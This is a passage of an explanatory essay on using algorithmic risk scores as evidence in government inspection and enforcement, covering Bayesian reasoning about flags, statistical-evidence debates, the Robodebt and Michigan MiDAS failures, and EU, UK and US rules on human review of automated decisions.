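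An inspector may also want to override a list because it seems unfair. In the city with 800 restaurants, flagging equal numbers of A and B owners would mean dropping 40 B restaurants and adding 40 owned by A. If the dropped restaurants each had a 35% chance of a serious violation and the added ones 25%, inspectors would find about four fewer violations. The agency has to decide whether to accept that loss in exchange for equal numbers. An inspector who made that decision alone, for one neighbourhood, would treat B owners there differently from B owners elsewhere. It would be better to report the pattern so that the agency can check the whole list. If the database wrongly lists a 60-seat restaurant as a takeaway, the inspector can correct the record.

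## How can an algorithm's output serve as evidence while a person decides?

An inspector who finds that the database has put a restaurant in the wrong category is treating the list as evidence that can be mistaken. Officials can treat other algorithmic outputs the same way, including those that point towards a penalty. For example, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has a tool that scans public contract data for bidding patterns that may indicate a cartel, according to National Law Review. Suppose it shows that three builders have won a council's contracts in strict rotation. The builders may have secretly agreed to take turns, or each may bid high whenever it is busy with the last contract it won.

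The tool can report the pattern and estimate how often it appears among builders who have no agreement. A person then has to know that the law forbids the agreement rather than the rotation, ask the builders for an explanation, and judge whether it is good enough. The authority says its technology complements legal and economic analysis rather than replacing it.

### A case to answer

In discrimination law, statistics already serve as evidence while a person decides. In the EU cases that Wachter and colleagues describe, a worker can establish a prima facie case with figures showing that a rule harms one group much more than others. This means the evidence is strong enough that the employer must answer it. A measure such as conditional demographic disparity can help to make that case but cannot establish a breach, because the employer may still justify the rule.

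An agency could similarly use the rotation of contracts as grounds for demanding the builders' bid papers. If the papers show that each high bid came when the builder had no spare staff, the agency needs better evidence or should drop the case. An employer who cannot justify a discriminatory rule loses, but an agency that wants to impose a penalty usually still has to prove the breach, even if a builder cannot explain its bids. A builder's silence adds to the evidence only if an innocent builder would have been more likely to reply than a guilty one.

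Courts disagree about when statistics alone should require the other side to respond. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) discusses two five-to-four US Supreme Court decisions. In 1987, a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented an analysis showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence. The Court held that even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against him. In 2011, the Court refused to let 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, partly because company-wide gaps in promotion did not show which of them had suffered discrimination. If people must have evidence about their own case before the other side has to respond, nobody may ever have to explain a pattern that is visible only across many cases.

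### What a flag is worth

To judge how strongly an algorithm's flag suggests a breach, an official needs to know how often the algorithm is wrong and how common breaches are. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 firms, and 2% of them are breaking a safety rule. Its algorithm flags 80% of the firms in breach and 5% of the compliant ones. An inspector visits every flagged firm and checks whether its safety log seems falsified, which is the case at 60% of firms in breach and 3% of compliant firms.

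| | In breach | Compliant | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the tool | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Flagged, with a suspicious log | 96 | 15 | 87% |

Bayes's rule gives the same answer in two steps. The odds of a breach start at 2/98. The flag is 16 times as likely at a firm in breach as at a compliant firm (0.80/0.05), so it raises the odds to about 0.33, a probability of 25%. The log is 20 times as likely at a firm in breach, so it raises the odds to about 6.5, a probability of 87%.

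The probability that a flagged firm is in breach depends on how common breaches are. Chiao gives the example of a test that detects 90% of people who have a condition and clears 80% of those who don't. When 10% of people have the condition, a positive result is right about 33% of the time. When 30% have it, a positive result is right about 66% of the time. A tool's advertised detection and false positive rates are therefore not enough for an agency to work out how likely a flagged firm is to be in breach.

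The agency often cannot calculate the exact chance that a flag indicates a breach, because it finds breaches only where it inspects and so does not know the base rate. But it can give inspectors a range. If the base rate is between 1% and 4%, a flag from this tool means a 14% to 40% chance of a breach. An inspector who sees that range is less likely to treat the flag as a finding than one who sees only the words "high risk".

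### An inspector who has already seen the score

The rise from 25% to 87% assumes that the inspector's finding is independent of the flag, so that a compliant firm with a flag is no more likely to produce a suspicious log than a compliant firm without one. This assumption may fail if the inspector knows about the flag, because deciding whether a log looks falsified takes judgement.

Suppose the flag influences the inspector so strongly on one visit in five that any log would look suspicious. On the other visits, the inspector judges as carefully as before. Among the 650 flagged firms, the inspector then reports suspicious logs at about 109 firms in breach and 110 compliant ones. The chance that a reported firm is in breach falls from 87% to 50%. Even if the flag has this effect on only one visit in ten, the chance falls to 62%.

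The swayed inspector also catches more of the real violators, 109 instead of 96, so the agency might think the tool had made the inspector better at spotting violations. The agency would notice the extra false findings only if someone rechecked the logs without knowing which firms the tool had flagged.

Even an honest and careful inspector's report can also add less than 20-fold evidence when it repeats information the tool has already used. If the tool flagged a firm because of three complaints and the inspector's report cites the same three, the agency has counted them twice. The report should separate what the inspector found on site from what was already in the file.

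As a precaution, an agency can tell inspectors which rule to check but withhold the score, as the food trials in Las Vegas and Chicago did by hiding which visits came from the algorithm. But the reasons for a flag may show an inspector where to look. The agency could therefore have the inspector record an initial judgement before seeing the reasons, and reveal them while there is still time to look again.

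### Blue buses and prison yards

Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that a statistic alone, even an accurate one, should be enough to hold someone liable. In their standard example, a bus injures Jones, who cannot say which company it belonged to, and there are no witnesses. Blue Bus Co runs 90% of the buses in the area. Most people feel that a court should not make the company pay on that figure alone, although they might accept testimony that the bus was blue from a witness who is right less than 90% of the time.

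Judith Thomson argued in 1986 that what a person did must have helped to cause the evidence against them. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but Blue Bus Co would have the same market share whoever hit Jones. Chiao replies with an example in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nobody can tell which one held back. If the accused prisoner was among the attackers, his act is part of the reason the figure is 99 rather than 98. That figure is still only a statistic, so Thomson's test does not cleanly separate statistical evidence from evidence such as testimony.

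David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If Jones had not attacked the guard, a witness would probably not have accused him, but the figures for the yard would still make him look guilty. Enoch and colleagues did not think that a lack of sensitivity alone was a reason to reject statistics in court. They were more concerned about incentives, because a prisoner who knows that everyone in the yard will be convicted gains nothing by staying out of the fight.

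The same problem can arise with a risk score. Suppose complying with a rule costs a restaurant $300 a year, and the fine for a breach is $1,000. If inspectors catch half of the violators, a restaurant that breaks the rule can expect to pay $500, so complying is cheaper. If the city instead fined restaurants for their cuisine and the age of their building, complying would still cost $300 but would not change the chance of a fine.

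Chiao answers that the effect on incentives will vary, because people also obey the law for moral and social reasons and many don't know how courts treat evidence. He accepts that people who are often in court or get regular legal advice may respond more. Many regulated firms fit that description, so the incentive argument seems stronger for banks and chemical plants than for most individuals.

He also disputes the focus on a single case. Convicting everyone in the yard would produce 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, while acquitting everyone would free 99 attackers. A method that looks arbitrary in one case can therefore be the most accurate over many. Whether that makes it acceptable depends on how much worse it is to punish the innocent person than to free the guilty ones. Witnesses can also be mistaken, and an innocent person imprisoned on mistaken testimony suffers no less than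 one imprisoned on a statistic.

Chiao also considers the objection that the rule of law requires a court to check whether the government may use its power against this particular person. He replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they can do only by comparing each case with others on a limited number of features. He concludes that accuracy always counts in favour of an algorithm, though other values may outweigh it.

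Courts are inconsistent about statistical evidence. They routinely accept DNA evidence, whose force depends on how rare a profile is in the population. In cases that resemble the blue bus hypothetical, Chiao notes that an Illinois court let a claim proceed against a company that supplied 90% of a manufacturer's bolts, while a federal court rejected one against a company that supplied 75% to 80% of the tyres sold at a store.

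Chiao makes a good case that statistics are not a separate and inferior kind of evidence. But the bus and prison yard examples are hard cases because nobody can find out anything more. An inspector can usually visit the firm, so an agency that fines it on a score alone has chosen weaker evidence when better evidence was available. Chiao observes that courts are more willing to accept statistics where individual proof would cost too much.

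The sensitivity test can also compare algorithmic outputs. A restaurant's score based on past violations stays the same even if the owner cleaned the kitchen yesterday. A mismatch between a firm's tax return and customs records, like those used in Senegal, would probably not exist if the firm had declared its imports honestly. The mismatch is therefore much better evidence against the firm than the score is against the restaurant, even if both outputs imply the same probability of a breach.

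### Enough to inspect but not to fine

A 25% chance of a breach is a good reason to visit a firm. If the agency fined all 650 flagged firms instead, it would punish 490 that had done nothing wrong. A visit needs less evidence than a fine, partly because a mistaken visit does little harm.

Choosing whom to inspect and deciding whom to fine also involve different questions. Chiao draws on the philosopher Susan Haack's distinction between "S will probably do X" and "probably, S did X". The law requires a judge deciding on bail to assess how likely the defendant is to flee, so a probability answers the question directly. Choosing whom to inspect is similar. But to punish a firm for falsifying safety logs, an official must decide whether that firm did it, and a probability expresses only how unsure the official still is. An inspection can also correct the mistake that led to it, whereas a firm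 fined by mistake has to appeal.

The 87% is harder to dismiss, because it exceeds the "more likely than not" standard that many civil cases use. But if an inspector found the same kind of log at a firm the tool had not flagged, the chance of a breach would rise from about 0.4% to only 8%, because only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged firms are in breach. An agency that imposed fines based on these probabilities would punish the flagged firm and clear the unflagged one on identical evidence from the site. The flagged firm could reasonably complain that the agency had fined it for resembling firms that broke the rules.

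Ignoring the score once the visit begins would throw away information, so the agency would do better to keep investigating until the score hardly matters. If the inspector finds an email in which the manager orders staff to falsify the log, and such an email is 10,000 times more likely at a firm in breach than at a compliant one, the chance of a breach is at least 98% with or without the flag.

The firm's answer belongs in the calculation too. Suppose the flagged firm explains that a flood destroyed the original log and that staff copied it from a backup, and it produces the backup. If a compliant firm is ten times as likely as a firm in breach to be able to do this, the chance of a breach drops from 87% to about 40%. The official must also decide whether copying the log was allowed under the rule on replacement records.

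### Robodebt's averages

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received in error. The scheme had a stage for explanations, but officials treated a statistical estimate as proof unless someone rebutted it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) describes how the scheme worked, reproducing the overview from the royal commission (a formal public inquiry) that investigated it.

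The welfare department compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, or simply agreed with the total, a computer spread the income evenly over the period. It then calculated how much benefit the person should have received each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference.

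Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of such rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 benefit fortnights, and the student gets a bill for A$2,600 despite owing nothing.

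The department had matched the same kinds of data for years before Robodebt. Officers used a discrepancy as a reason to look for evidence. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details of each payment. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's total as sufficient grounds for a debt and left the recipient to disprove it.

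The initial evidence was too weak to make a prima facie case, even though people had a chance to answer it. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. A fortnightly average would have been right for someone with a steady wage, but people who move on and off benefits often don't have one. In 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady.

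People also had a poor chance to answer. Some of the debts went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Someone who never received a letter would not reply whether or not they owed money, so silence was very weak evidence of a debt. Others logged on and confirmed their employer's total, which was correct, but the department didn't warn them that it would average that figure. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

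According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to withdraw the debts and refund the money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026.

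The human checks around Robodebt failed too. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. Prosecution has more serious consequences and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the commission did not refer the two officials because there was too little admissible evidence to meet that standard.

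### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by letting a computer system called MiDAS determine who had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%.

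That figure covers only the first batch of reviews. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the computer alone had decided the cases reviewed in 2016. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

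The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so staff may not explain the difference. The second group's figures do show that involving a person was not enough to prevent errors. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a three-month period to show that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefit. This was much the same mistake as in Australia, and staff had based their decisions on those averages. All other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the reviewed cases.

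The agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to provide. Some of the people whose cases were reversed may therefore have committed fraud that nobody could now prove. The reversal rate measures how often the evidence was inadequate, which is still the right test of a system that issued penalties.

By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). It was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2024 a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

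### A mine missing from the list

An algorithm's output can also become the decision when it clears someone. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration used a computer program to identify mines with a possible pattern of serious violations, and Upper Big Branch was not on the latest list. The US Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) explains that the program had failed to count citations that a company had neither paid nor contested. The mine had eight of these, and if the program had counted them, the mine would very likely have received a warning letter in October 2009.

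The department also said that the error had no impact on the disaster. A letter would have given the mine 90 days to cut its serious violations by 30%, or to below the industry average. The mine cut them by nearly 65% between October and December anyway, so it would have avoided the tougher enforcement that follows a failure to improve. The department had an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning about the penalty is sound. However, the mine exploded a few months after comfortably meeting the target, which raises doubts about the measure itself.

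The mine would not necessarily have been safer if people had made the choice. The US Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found three logic errors in the program. It also found that for almost 17 years before the program, district staff had looked for such patterns using records and their own experience, but had documented little of this work and had put no mines in the tougher category. MSHA issued its only notice in 2008 and never enforced it, because a review body changed some of the citations behind it.

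An abandoned proposal from 1980 might have worked better than either method. At least three experienced employees would have weighed the figures alongside other facts about each mine and documented their judgement. They could have asked why a mine with a long record of violations was missing from a list, but only if they also reviewed some mines that the program had not selected.

### When "only evidence" is just a label

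Sceptics can fairly object that every agency calls its algorithm an aid to judgement, as Robodebt's defenders did. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials said averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when people had not supplied anything better. That description was compatible with a system that raised most of its debts from averages.

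The difference between evidence and a decision is clearer when nobody acts. In Australia, an unanswered letter led to a debt. If a flag were only evidence, an unanswered letter would leave the agency with the same weak case as before, and an officer would have to find more evidence or close the file. The agency would lose some money that people owed, but it would no longer collect debts from people just because they had moved house and missed the letter.

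Review results can also reveal when officials are treating a flag as a label rather than as evidence. If an agency's tests show that about 25% of flagged firms are in breach, its officials should clear about three quarters of them. If they confirm 90%, either the tool is far better than the tests suggested or the officials are mostly repeating its output. Rechecking a random sample of the confirmed cases, with the score hidden, would show which explanation is right.

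Officials also need information that the algorithm did not supply, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County had. Michigan's staff could contact claimants and employers but often relied on the averaged wages anyway. An agency can make such reliance harder by requiring the official to write down the evidence for each element of the breach without mentioning the score. In a case based on averaged wages, the official would have had to state what the person earned in each disputed week, and would have found that the file did not contain those figures.

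People accused of a breach need enough information to contest the accusation. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, so recipients could not tell which assumption was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to a review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The student with the A$2,600 bill would have needed to see only the line showing A$500 of income in a fortnight when the student had no job.

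## What does the law ask of human review, and does the review work?

The Robodebt commission wanted people to have a clear route to a review. Europe, Britain and the United States also have rules that make human review a safeguard when public bodies use algorithms. The rules differ in whom they protect and when they apply, and many inspection tools fall outside the most detailed ones.

### The power to disregard an output

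The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

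Article 26 puts a matching duty on the agency that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer needs or when a reviewer should disagree with the system. An agency could therefore design its oversight as the law requires and still have inspectors who reverse every score or never reverse any.

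Lawmakers were more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border work.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the kinds of system that regulators are most likely to use, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were behind schedule. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launched a welfare-fraud score in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design could therefore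 use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

### Inspection tools outside the list

The start date makes no difference for many inspection tools, because Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, has no entry for choosing which restaurants, factories or companies to inspect. A use missing from the list is not high-risk under this part of the law. The list does include tools that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reclaim those benefits, so Amsterdam's welfare model would probably count as high-risk.

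Robodebt also reclaimed benefits, but it might have fallen outside the Act for another reason. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and income averaging is fixed arithmetic.

Law enforcement is on the list, but here the term refers to crime. Recital 59, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, excludes tools intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, describe a customs tool that estimates how likely goods are to break rules on food safety, product safety or waste. They say the tool is not high-risk, although officers act on its output. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page also treats customs tools that assess consignments as out of scope, and notes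 that some of them use an importer's past irregularities.

A customs tool can move onto the list if the authority uses it to investigate crime, for example by profiling suspected smugglers. Governments cannot always prevent this by calling an offence administrative because, according to the draft guidelines, EU courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A tax authority that imposes very heavy surcharges may therefore be less sure that its tools are off the list than the recital suggests.

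Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool off the high-risk list. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change what a system is for, and a maker cannot make an eligibility tool low-risk just by requiring an official to approve each result. The Act exempts tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

The list depends on a tool's purpose and who uses it, which are only rough guides to how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving out a tool that helps a customs officer decide which container to open is easy to defend, since a mistaken check does little harm, but the exclusion is harder to defend for a tax authority's tool that triggers an audit and ties up a sole trader's refund for a year.

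Under the 2026 amendments, an agency whose tool is not on the list may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency needs such data to calculate conditional demographic disparity for its restaurant score.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's explanatory notes mention fraud and tax evasion as areas where a law may authorise such decisions.

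The right in Article 22 belongs to people, not companies. If a computer suspended restaurant licences automatically, an owner who traded in her own name could probably invoke it, but a company running an identical kitchen would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the European Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

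The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

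The same reasoning could apply to enforcement. Suppose a welfare office buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payments in 97 of every 100 cases with a high score. The contractor's score may legally count as the decision, even though an official signs every letter. If a high score leads only to a home visit or a request for documents, Article 22 is less likely to apply, because the effect on the person is smaller.

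The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement may only mean that the score is usually right, so the office could defend itself only with a record of what each official checked.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. It was happier with a draft compromise among the member states, which it said preserved safeguards including the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

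### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions about people. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

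Under the British law, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a reviewer who just signs is not enough. When an organisation judges whether involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Like Article 22, these rules protect individuals, so most firms the Financial Conduct Authority supervises could not use them to challenge its planned AI agents.

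The most relevant American text, Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, is advice rather than law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that received Karanicolas's report, adopted it in December 2024. It recommends that staff who rely on a tool's output for enforcement decisions be trained in the tool's limits and in how to assess the output before relying on it. It also recommends that agencies give people an effective way to complain about a tool or its results and, when notifying someone of an action in an inspection, audit or prosecution, specify whether an algorithmic tool provided a meaningful basis for that action.

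These recommendations cover regulated companies as well as people. A chemical company that learned an algorithm had prompted an inspection could ask which records the tool used, and might find that they included a neighbouring plant's leak. The notice would be less useful if every letter carried the same sentence about algorithms. Agencies also have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" basis.

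Some of the guidance that the recommendation cites is no longer in force. President Trump revoked one source, an executive order, in January 2025, and the White House budget office replaced another, its memo M-24-10, with M-25-21 that April. The new memo binds federal agencies and applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. The older memo also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-influenced decision, but the new one does not list this as a separate requirement.

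The EPA's tool for ranking hazardous-waste sites is labelled high-impact. A European environmental agency could use a similar tool to rank companies' sites without coming under Article 14, so the American rules cover more in this respect. They are also easier to relax, because a later administration can replace a memo and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

None of these rules specifies which outputs an inspector should reverse. A law that also covers exam marking and asylum claims can hardly set out when a food inspector should distrust a score. But the rules therefore depend on the assumption that people with the power to overrule an algorithm will mostly use that power well.

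### The case against human oversight policies

Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others require an official to keep discretion over the final decision. The rest require "meaningful" human involvement, which was meant to address officials approving decisions without checking them.

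Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of the three. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they do override it they often make the result worse, as most of the bail judges did. Requiring "meaningful" involvement does not make people better at either task.

The second objection is that oversight policies make bad tools look acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency knows that 400 of every 1,000 demands drafted by its system are wrong, but launches the system anyway because staff will check each demand. If the staff catch a quarter of the errors, 300 people still get a wrong demand, and each of their files contains an official's approval. Those officials are also likely to get the blame, rather than the managers who bought the system. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat oversight as a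 panacea and stop worrying about the AI itself.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

This would probably have stopped Robodebt, whose designers could not have shown that averaged income proved a debt. It could also block useful tools, because an agency usually learns how its inspectors respond to a score by trying it. A strict demand for evidence in advance would therefore have to allow pilots. While an agency waits for approval, its staff also keep choosing cases by methods that nobody has had to justify, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

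### Following too much, or only when it suits

Automation bias is the best-known reason for doubting reviewers. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, people using it were more likely to miss the problem than people working without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though accurate instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

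Inspectors can wrongly defer to a low score or a high one. An inspector who ignores rotting food because the restaurant's score was low should have overridden the score upward, and one who writes up a sound kitchen because its score was high should have overridden it downward. Article 14 fits the second mistake better because it refers to reversing an output, and a restaurant that the algorithm never flagged may have no output for anyone to review.

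More recent evidence from government is less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The researchers gave participants a prediction and other information that cast doubt on it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, which had 605 people, or in the other two.

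This offers only limited reassurance, because the experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person. Participants could have trusted both too much, and the comparison would not have shown it. Inspectors may therefore defer to a mistaken score as readily as they would to a mistaken colleague.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants did this when the advice was unfavourable to someone from an ethnic minority, and again it made no difference whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

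The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, which is plausible. If so, that alertness could fade. But civil servants may already have differed from the public before the scandal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

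Selective adherence would be a serious problem for rules that let reviewers override a score freely. Suppose a score flags 200 restaurants, 100 owned by members of each of two groups, and the flags are equally reliable for both. An inspector drops 30 restaurants from the first group because the owners seem respectable, but only 10 from the second. The rules would permit each of these 40 overrides, but together they leave 70 restaurants to inspect in the first group and 90 in the second.

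Reviewers can also fail to correct unfairness in the tool. Alexia Gaudeul, Ottla Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

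Some of that failure was predictable, because people who judge one case at a time, like the tax auditors, can hardly see a pattern across many. But in follow-up interviews the researchers also found that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

### What reviewers need

Defenders of human review reply that many of its failures occur because reviewers lack time to check the case, information that the algorithm did not supply, or the authority to disagree without being punished. Allegheny County's hotline staff had information of their own, as did the university admissions officers, who had each applicant's whole file.

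The best recent evidence comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the X-rays, two read the riskiest, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with similar false alarm rates of 1.5% and 1.4%. In the 2026 follow-up, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

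The radiologists had training, authority and the X-ray itself, which is much better evidence than a score. The trial shows that people and an algorithm can work well together under those conditions, but not how much the human review contributed, because the AI did not decide alone for any group of women. Radiologists also get clearer signs and quicker feedback from reading X-rays than inspectors get from choosing firms in an office.

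Time is the easiest of these conditions to lose. Suppose a benefits agency has 12 review officers, who each spend 1,500 hours a year checking flagged cases. If the system flags 9,000 cases a year, they have two hours for each one, enough to phone an employer and get weekly pay records. If a new data source raises the number of flags to 27,000, they have 40 minutes. They could still do the full check on a third of the cases, but they would have no time for the rest. Because the officers' training and authority have not changed, the agency could argue that it still meets Article 26, unless a court decides that "necessary support" includes enough staff.

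Even a well-equipped reviewer will sometimes cancel a decision that was right. If w is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers correct, and f is the share of sound decisions that they wrongly reverse, then review reduces the number of mistakes only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f

Suppose 100 of 1,000 benefit demands are wrong. Reviewers cancel half of the wrong ones, which corrects 50 mistakes, but they also cancel 6% of the 900 sound ones, which creates 54. By a simple count, the review does slightly more harm than good. If 300 of the demands were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 150 mistakes and create 42.

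A simple count of mistakes treats both kinds as equally bad, which few people would accept for penalties and debts. When a reviewer cancels a sound demand, the government loses some money, but sending a wrong demand can leave a family unable to pay its rent. If the agency considers sending a wrong demand five times as bad as cancelling a sound one, the review in the first example is worth having as long as reviewers cancel fewer than about 28% of the sound demands.

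## How can an agency set limits on overriding and test whether it helps?

To tell whether human review does more good than harm, an agency needs to know how often its staff reverse correct decisions. This means recording the reversals and checking some of them later. The agency can also limit when staff may override.

Setting no limits on overriding requires the least administration. An inspector who distrusts the list can go somewhere else without filling in a form or waiting for approval. But the agency's records then show only where the inspector went, not which listed restaurant was skipped or why.

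### Written reasons

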